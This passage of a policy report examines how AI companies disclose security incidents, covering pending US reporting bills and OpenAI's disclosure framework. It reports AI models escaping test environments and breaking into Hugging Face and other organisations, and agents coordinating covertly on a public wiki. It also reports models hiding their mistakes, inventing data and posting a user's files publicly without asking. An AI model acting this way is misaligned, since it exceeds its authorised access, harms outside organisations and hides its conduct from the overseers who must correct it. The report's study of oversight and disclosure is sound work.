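A demand for documents on "safety incidents" might well cover a theft from a staff forum, depending on how the FTC defined the term. In 2023 OpenAI could have argued that stolen research had nothing to do with consumers. That argument would be harder to make now if the agency had asked about security incidents directly. But the FTC has to think to ask, and a company may have no duty to report a theft that happens after it has answered. The answers also usually stay confidential.

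### Two bills in Congress

Two House bills from the summer of 2026 would drop the injury requirement. Neither appears to have become law by early December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed a federal bill on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law, but its clauses on stolen weights and loss of control don't mention death or injury. A company would have to report stolen weights to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of having good reason to believe the theft had happened. The forum breach still wouldn't count, because the hacker took no weights.

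The bill would impose fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, far more than the states' fines. In the worked example, the fine must reach $150 million before staying silent costs a company as much as disclosing the theft. The bill's fines could reach that amount after 150 days. About 450 days passed between OpenAI's staff meeting and the *Times* article.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, comes closest to covering the forum breach. It would require companies to report stolen weights, and attempted thefts that had a credible prospect of success, to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days. It defines weights to include "other internal artifacts" of a model that are sufficient to reproduce it. A lawyer could try to argue that this phrase covers a complete training recipe, though a recipe is more naturally a description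 of how to make a model than a part of one.

The bill's clause on near misses is more likely to cover the forum breach. A company would have to report if a theft of weights was reasonably likely and would have seriously threatened national security or public safety, but failed to happen only through luck or for some other reason unrelated to the company's safeguards. Whether the clause applies therefore depends on why the hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI built its models. OpenAI would have had nothing to report if good defences stopped the hacker, but it might have if the hacker could easily have gone further and didn't try. Saunders's testimony that hundreds of engineers could have taken GPT-4 gives reason to ask which was the case, and OpenAI would have had to investigate to know whether it had a duty to report.

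Moran's bill would also protect companies that report. The government could not use a report to regulate or punish the company, and nobody could use it as evidence against the company in court. Investigators could still build a case from other evidence. The Secretary would have to inform congressional leaders within 30 days, so they would learn of an incident even if the public didn't.

A federal law could also replace the state ones. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan earlier circulated a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Replacing California's rule with the FRONTIER Act's would improve the reporting of thefts, since California's rule hardly covers them. But it would be bad for Congress to override the state laws without replacing them.

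### Should companies have to report more?

None of these texts contain wording that would cover the forum breach. A law that did cover it might require companies to report the theft of unpublished technical information that would significantly help someone else train a frontier model. Companies could make the report to the government in confidence.

The best argument for such a rule is that it would warn officials in time to act. Stolen research is worth most in the first months, and the hacker may be using a flaw that works on other companies too. If the law requires a report only after an injury, officials have no chance to look for the thief or warn the next victim. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report SB 53 was meant to put into practice, say the benefits of incident reporting include finding unexpected risks early and preventing costly accidents. They add that it places a fairly small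 burden on companies, which have to do something only when an incident occurs.

But they also recommend starting with a narrow definition, because reporting systems in other fields have sometimes required too much reporting, "drowning signal in noise". Officials need staff to read the reports, and the federal cyber incident law is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though the researchers expect the benefits to be far greater. Some companies won't report a theft even when the law requires it, or won't notice that anything was stolen.

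The worry about noise is much weaker for frontier developers than for business in general. The cyber incident rule, as proposed in 2024, would cover roughly 316,000 organisations, while perhaps ten or twenty companies train models above 10^26 operations. If twenty companies each reported one successful theft a month, officials would receive 240 reports a year, which a small team could read. But any large company gets phishing emails every day, and a rule that covered every attempt would overwhelm the office with reports, so Moran's limit to attempts with a credible prospect of success is sensible.

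"Significantly help" is a vague test, and a company that wanted to stay silent would interpret it in its own favor. The executives who decided that the forum breach was no threat to national security might also have decided that the stolen discussions would not significantly help anyone. The rule could reduce this discretion by covering any successful break-in to a system where staff discuss unreleased models, whatever the hacker took. Companies would have to report more trivial break-ins, but they could decide within a day whether the rule applied, without estimating what their research is worth.

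A more serious objection is that the reports themselves would attract hackers. An office that collected descriptions of how intruders got into every leading AI company would be an excellent target for a foreign intelligence service. Something similar happened in January 2024, when hackers broke into an online tool where CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, kept chemical plants' assessments of their own weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the data, but it had to warn the plants of the possibility.

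Companies can keep secrets out of these reports by writing very little. SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI could have described the forum breach in two sentences without mentioning the stolen ideas or how the hacker got in. Officials who needed the technical details could have asked for them in person. The report would have embarrassed OpenAI, but a spy who read it would have learned only that the company had once had a break-in.

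It is also fair to object in principle that a theft of trade secrets mainly hurts the company that owned them, and that the law doesn't make a drinks company report a stolen recipe. The case for treating AI companies differently depends on whether their secrets could help someone build something dangerous. That was doubtful in early 2023, but it is much less doubtful for the research behind models that can now break into other companies' systems by themselves.

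Lawmakers can reasonably start with a narrow rule and widen it later, and Bommasani and colleagues note that California has expanded its data breach law several times as new threats appeared. But officials can learn from a narrow rule only if companies report something under it. Because California and New York count a theft only if it injures someone, they may go years without receiving a report of one, and would have no evidence for deciding whether to widen the definition. If they removed the injury requirement and added algorithmic secrets, the rule would still cover only a few kinds of theft at a couple of dozen companies.

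## Do AI companies now disclose security incidents without being forced to?

OpenAI now discloses much more than it did in 2023, often within days. But in most of the publicly known incidents of 2025 and 2026, people outside the company already knew something had happened, or customers had to act to protect themselves. No AI company in the cases below announced, without such pressure, that an outsider had stolen its research.

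AI companies also have more kinds of incident to disclose than they did in 2023, when the worry was about people breaking in. By the summer of 2026, they had to explain incidents in which their own AI models entered other organisations' systems or broke rules.

### Intrusions by outsiders

Mixpanel analysed how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. It learned on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had copied some of its data, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). Mixpanel's notice, quoted in Security Affairs' *OpenAI data may have been exposed after a cyberattack*, dates the first detection to 8 November. The copied data included names, email addresses and approximate locations of OpenAI's customers. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and gave it the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI published its post the next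 day, started notifying customers, and stopped using Mixpanel.

On 19 December, OpenAI clarified the post, which had mentioned only users of the developer service. The data also covered some ChatGPT users, including people who had sent in help requests. OpenAI says it had included all of them in the original round of notifications, so the omission misled the public more than the people affected.

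The Mixpanel case is weak evidence that AI companies have become more open about security incidents. It involved personal data, which the older privacy laws cover, and OpenAI was writing to the victims anyway, any of whom could have posted the message online. OpenAI could also truthfully say that the break-in happened at a supplier.

The next case is more like the forum breach. On 11 May 2026 hackers tampered with TanStack, a collection of free software that many programmers use, according to OffSeq's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. Two days later OpenAI announced in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the attack had reached two employees' computers. It said the hackers had taken a limited number of credentials (passwords or digital keys) from its internal code repositories, but that it had found no evidence that they had taken customer data or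 intellectual property.

Outsiders had got into OpenAI's internal systems and taken something that belonged to the company, not its customers. OpenAI told the public within two days and admitted that the two computers lacked protections it was still rolling out. It could have kept this breach secret for the same reason it reportedly kept the forum breach secret.

But OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about TanStack. The wider attack was already public, and the repositories held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company had to replace them, so everyone who used its apps on a Mac had to update by 12 June. It would have struggled to explain the update without mentioning the attack. OpenAI could also say that its research was safe, which made the attack easier to disclose than a theft of research would have been.

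In July 2026 the security company Hacktron got into OpenAI's systems through OpenAI's community forum, a public site where customers help each other. This was separate from the staff forum breached in 2023. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) reports that Hacktron reached several employees' ChatGPT accounts on 25 July and used one of them to get into OpenAI's internal code. They stopped after leaving a harmless proposed change there as proof. They had reported the weakness through OpenAI's bug bounty programme that morning, and about 14 hours later OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its side of the problem.

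OpenAI paid them $6,500 on 1 September. It pointed out that the payment was only for the weakness on OpenAI's side and that its programme excluded testing of the community forum, which another company, Discourse, hosted. Hacktron published its account on 13 September, 50 days after the entry.

Hacktron arguably got further than the 2023 hacker, since Metz reported that the forum breach did not expose the code behind OpenAI's AI. Yet it seems to have been Hacktron that told the public. OpenAI's news page, *Security*, lists nine posts between 4 August and 30 September, and none of their titles mentions the episode.

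OpenAI has a good defence, though. The finders were friendly and say they avoided learning anything sensitive. Discourse, which Hacktron had also told, warned its own customers publicly on 28 July, three days after the intrusion. So the people who most needed to act learned of the problem quickly, even though nobody had told them about OpenAI. This is roughly how security researchers think disclosure should work.

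In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top bug bounty reward to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Bigger rewards should bring the company more private reports from friendly hackers, but they don't oblige it to share those reports with anyone else.

A private online group gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day it launched, according to a summary on the developer site daily.dev. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability. The company confirmed that it was investigating and said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Companies usually confirm an investigation after someone else has asked about it, so this was probably not a voluntary disclosure, but a short summary is weak evidence either way.

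### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment during tests of their hacking ability and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another AI platform, on 9 July and reached Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

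The first disclosure came from Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) announced that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials earlier that week. The company was still working out whether the intruder had taken customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens, hired outside investigators and told law enforcement.

Hugging Face did not know who was responsible. It had worked out that AI agents carried out the attack, but not which company's model they ran on. It still disclosed the attack publicly, much as Google did in 2010.

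The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. It wanted to know whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to investigate further, and on 20 July they connected their own models to the attack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) told the public that its models were responsible.

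One day is very fast. OpenAI could have apologised to Hugging Face privately and asked it to keep quiet. OpenAI also told the public something Hugging Face couldn't work out.

On the other hand, OpenAI couldn't count on its role staying secret. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, had specialists studying it, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. In the earlier example, a company does better to disclose once the chance of exposure passes one half, and the chance here was surely higher. OpenAI had both selfish and ethical reasons to tell the public, so its decision can't show which motivated it.

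OpenAI disclosed the rest of the story in stages. Executives elsewhere in the industry demanded more detail, and on 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 28 July the company said that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 5 August OpenAI researchers revealed that the agents had broken into part of the company's own testing infrastructure weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

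The full report followed on 26 August, 36 days after the first admission. It revealed that an internal team had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

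The report counts in OpenAI's favour more than the quick admission does. Nobody outside the company could have known what an internal team had seen in May, and a company that only wanted to limit the damage would probably have left it out.

### The wiki incident

Nine days after that report, on 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective revealed that AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers. OpenAI had not disclosed this. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the site's edit history.

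The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the site for weeks to communicate with each other. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, which it called the "wiki incident", and said it would publish rules for reporting such behaviour.

The wiki incident did much less damage than the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents filled a dormant website with strange messages, which is a nuisance to its owner, but nothing suggests that they took anyone's private data. OpenAI might reasonably have thought the incident was too minor for a separate announcement.

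The timing is harder to excuse. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the wiki by June and had taken steps to cut off the agents' access. If so, the company knew throughout the Hugging Face affair, while the industry was asking what else its agents had done. It published a long report on unauthorised communication between agents, but still left the public to learn about the wiki from somebody else. However, the researchers only inferred that OpenAI knew by June, and the company may have blocked the site without knowing what was on it.

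This is the 2026 case that most resembles OpenAI's handling of the forum breach. The company may have known for months, it judged or assumed that the public didn't need to know, and outsiders eventually published the story.

### Other companies and outside testers

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed two further incidents, both at organisations that test its models. The first was at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which noticed on 28 July that models had gone beyond the limits of a test and told OpenAI on 3 August. AISI counted 19 events. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the other 17 involved a different company's. In the second incident, at the security company Irregular, an OpenAI model entered a real website during a test. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and the affected outsiders received a warning.

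OpenAI published within a day of hearing from AISI and within six days of hearing from Irregular. In both cases another organisation held the evidence, and AISI published its own account.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI's admission led other frontier developers to look for similar incidents, and that Anthropic found three Claude models that had hacked real organisations during tests run by outside groups. Anthropic announced its first cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI took responsibility. By 9 September it had disclosed four, which it examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

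Meta and Google later confirmed incidents of their own. CNN covered Meta's in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express covered Google's in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). These dates show when the public found out, but not how long each company had known. A company that finds an old incident in a review and publishes it the next week has behaved very differently from one that knew all along and waited for a rival to disclose its own first.

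The reviews also illustrate a benefit of disclosure that goes to organisations other than the one disclosing. After OpenAI described what its models did, other companies knew what to look for in their own records, and several organisations learned that a model had been in their systems.

### The timelines side by side

The table shows how many days after discovery each incident became public. "Not mentioned" in the last column means the company's announcement doesn't mention the police.

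| Incident | When it happened | Discovery | First public word | Days elapsed | Who spoke first | Customers or outsiders affected | Law enforcement told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum breach | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | 4 July 2024 | At least 431 | *The New York Times* | No customer or partner data taken, according to Metz's sources | No |
| Mixpanel | November 2025 | 8 or 9 November, by Mixpanel | 26 November 2025 | 17 or 18; 1 after OpenAI received the data | The companies themselves | OpenAI's customers | Not mentioned |
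| TanStack | 11 May 2026 | 11 to 13 May | 13 May 2026 | At most 2 | OpenAI, about its own part | Mac users had to update their apps | Not mentioned |
| Models inside OpenAI's own systems | From May 2026 | Partly in late May; security incident opened 5 July | 5 August 2026 | 31 from 5 July | OpenAI | None known | Not established |
| Hugging Face breach | From 11 July 2026 | Between 12 and 16 July | 16 July 2026 | At most 4 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Yes, by Hugging Face |
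| OpenAI's part in that breach | From 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July 2026 | 1 | OpenAI | Hugging Face; accounts on other services | Not mentioned |
| AISI tests | From 25 July 2026 | 28 July, by AISI | By 4 August 2026 | 7 | AISI and OpenAI | Outside online services | Not mentioned |
| Irregular tests | July 2026 or earlier | By 29 July | 4 August 2026 | At least 6 | OpenAI, about its own model | The owner of a website | Not mentioned |
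| Hacktron | 25 July 2026 | 25 July | 13 September 2026 | 50 | Hacktron | OpenAI employees' accounts | Not mentioned |
| Wiki incident | By June 2026, researchers suggest | By June, researchers suggest | 4 September 2026 | At least 66, if OpenAI knew in June | Outside researchers | The wiki's owner | Not established |
| Anthropic's models | Not established | Not established | From 30 July 2026 | Not established | Anthropic | Several organisations | Not established |
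| Meta's model | Not established | Not established | August 2026 | Not established | Not established | One company | Not established |
| Google's models | Not established | Not established | September 2026 | Not established | Not established | Three companies | Not established |

OpenAI disclosed incidents fastest when an outside organisation had already announced them or held the evidence. It published one day after linking its models to Hugging Face, and within a week of hearing from its testers. The three longest delays since 2023 were in cases where the wider public could not have known that OpenAI was involved, or that anything had happened.

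This is the pattern one would expect if companies disclose mainly what they expect to come out, but there are innocent explanations for some of it. Companies need time to investigate, and the cases that took longer may have been harder to understand. Publishing Hacktron's findings before every user of the software had a fix would have been irresponsible. With so few cases, two or three unusual ones could also account for the whole pattern.

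Among OpenAI's other incidents with known dates, even the longest disclosure delay was far shorter than the forum breach's. Whatever the motive, the company's disclosure practice has changed since 2023.

Hugging Face is the only company in the table known to have told law enforcement. Companies have a reason to be slower to call the police about incidents caused by their own models than about thefts by outside hackers, where the company is the victim, because reporting their own model may invite an investigation of their staff.

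### OpenAI's new rules

*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out the rules OpenAI had promised. Misalignment means that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, such as cheating on a test or hiding its mistakes.

Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then review it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

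- cases that are ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days;
- cases that need a minor investigation, which it aims to publish within 12 business days;
- cases that need a larger investigation, usually complex ones involving other organisations, which will take longer.

OpenAI says it leans towards publishing even when it isn't sure an incident matters. It may publish a first notice before an investigation ends. It may also hold back details for security or legal reasons, or to give another company time to fix a flaw. An employee who wants to disclose a case but is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

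OpenAI published six cases with the framework. In one, models in training tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. In another, models put a user's files on public websites without asking. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have known about these cases, so they are the best evidence that it now discloses some things it could have kept secret. However, OpenAI published them eleven days after admitting that it had kept quiet about the wiki, when it badly needed to look open.

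Not all six cases were recent, either. OpenAI wrote that it had observed them in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin report that the earliest happened in October 2025, about eleven months before publication. Both can be true if the company noticed the behaviour long after it occurred. In that case, the deadlines would be a poor guide to how soon the public hears about an incident, because a company can't report one it hasn't noticed.

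The framework's main weakness is its third track, the only one without a fixed deadline. This track is meant for complex cases involving other organisations, so it could have applied to the incident that led OpenAI to write the rules, since the wiki belonged to somebody else. If OpenAI knew about the incident by the end of June, the 12-day track would have required it to publish by mid-July, seven weeks before the researchers did.

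OpenAI has continued to disclose incidents since then. It announced that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (*OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*, an Associated Press report of 26 September 2026, carried by SecurityWeek). Sam Altman said the company was still extensively reviewing how its agents had used the internet.

### Would the rules cover a theft like the one in 2023?

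The framework would not cover the forum breach, because it applies to models that misbehave, and in the breach a person stole from OpenAI. If an employee reported the theft through the framework's procedure, the reviewers could correctly answer that it was outside their remit.

OpenAI could easily extend the framework to intrusions. If it had applied to the forum breach, the company would have had to publish by 16 May 2023, nearly 14 months before the *Times* did. This assumes that the 12 business days started on the last day of April 2023, the month when executives told the staff. Executives could still have used the security exception to avoid publishing, at least until they had fixed the underlying issue. An employee who objected would have appealed to senior leadership, the people who reportedly decided to keep the theft secret.

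OpenAI's other policies don't fill the gap. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's AI law and the EU's code. Those rules mostly don't cover the theft of research, so a company can comply without promising to report it.

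OpenAI does sometimes publicise attempts to copy its technology. On 30 September it published a post called "Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign". Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which lets a rival acquire some of the original model's abilities without breaking in. As its title suggests, the post announces that OpenAI acted against the campaign. Publicising this benefits the company because it looks vigilant and its rivals look like thieves. OpenAI would look careless if it announced that a hacker had read and taken its staff's research discussions.

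The framework is also only a promise. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide standard existed, and that it hoped to help shape shared standards and regulation. OpenAI can change the rules at any time, and outsiders can't check whether it is following them. If it leaves a case out, they won't know that a deadline applied.

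### The critics

Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman on 9 September, a week before the framework appeared. Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of limiting the independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident and of not disclosing everything its agents had done. He asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation, and of every website they had used to coordinate. He also asked when OpenAI had learned about those websites, why it hadn't disclosed them, and when it had informed its Safety and Security Committee. He set a deadline of 24 September.

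His complaint about the investigation concerned the work of METR and Redwood Research. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That week includes the break-in at Hugging Face, but not the activity in May and June or OpenAI's response after 19 July. If the researchers' dates for the wiki are right, the wiki also fell outside that week.

OpenAI did give METR about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their raw reasoning. METR thanked the company and called this "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. OpenAI had also said in July that the two organisations would publish the terms of their work, so it wasn't hiding the limits. Few companies let outsiders read records of their own failure. But an investigator with only one week of records can't discover what happened in the other weeks, and Blumenthal was right to ask who had chosen the dates.

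Forlini's criticisms are mostly about the 37-page technical report. It omits the instructions that OpenAI's researchers gave the models, and the company did not respond when she asked about them. Without the instructions, outsiders can't tell how clearly the researchers told the models to leave other companies alone. She also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's, which includes code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report does not reproduce the messages the agents left for each other, though the company's shorter blog post, published the same day, quotes several.

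The missing code is easier to defend than the missing instructions, which would mostly help people judge the company.

OpenAI has accepted part of the blame. Chen told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because the company's security controls were not good enough to catch the behaviour and because its models had improved faster than it expected. Many security experts put more weight on the inadequate controls, and say that basic precautions would have prevented many such incidents.

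Blumenthal based many of his questions on OpenAI's own disclosures and the investigation it had commissioned, so he could not have asked them of a company that had published nothing. Other companies may conclude that publishing a detailed report mainly brings more letters from senators. Blumenthal's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make independent audits compulsory, so that companies would face the same questions whether or not they disclosed incidents voluntarily.

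### Incidents that are still secret

A table of known incidents can't show how often companies keep quiet, because it leaves out every incident they successfully hid. Suppose AI companies have 20 incidents in a year, disclose ten within a week and hide the other ten. If reporters uncover two of the hidden ones, the public will know of 12 incidents, and companies will seem to have promptly disclosed ten of the 12, or 83%, when the true figure is 50%.

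Recent disclosures also look quicker than they should, because incidents that are still hidden can't be counted. If a company discovered a theft on 25 July 2026, the day of Hacktron's report, and disclosed it by 5 December, the delay would be at most 133 days. If the company hid the theft for as long as OpenAI hid the forum breach, the public wouldn't hear about it until the end of September 2027 at the earliest. A similar table drawn up at the end of 2023 would have left out the forum breach.

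Some incidents are also easier than others for outsiders to discover. Outsiders found the wiki incident because the agents had written thousands of messages on a public website that kept its edit history. Hugging Face found its intruder because the break-in was in its own systems. A hacker who copies discussions from a company's internal chat leaves evidence only with that company, so a theft like the one in 2023 is among the hardest incidents for anyone else to discover.

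There is some evidence that models had caused more incidents than the public had heard about by September. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI's disclosures later that month support the remark. There is no comparable testimony about thefts by outsiders, perhaps because they are rare or because the people who know about them haven't talked.
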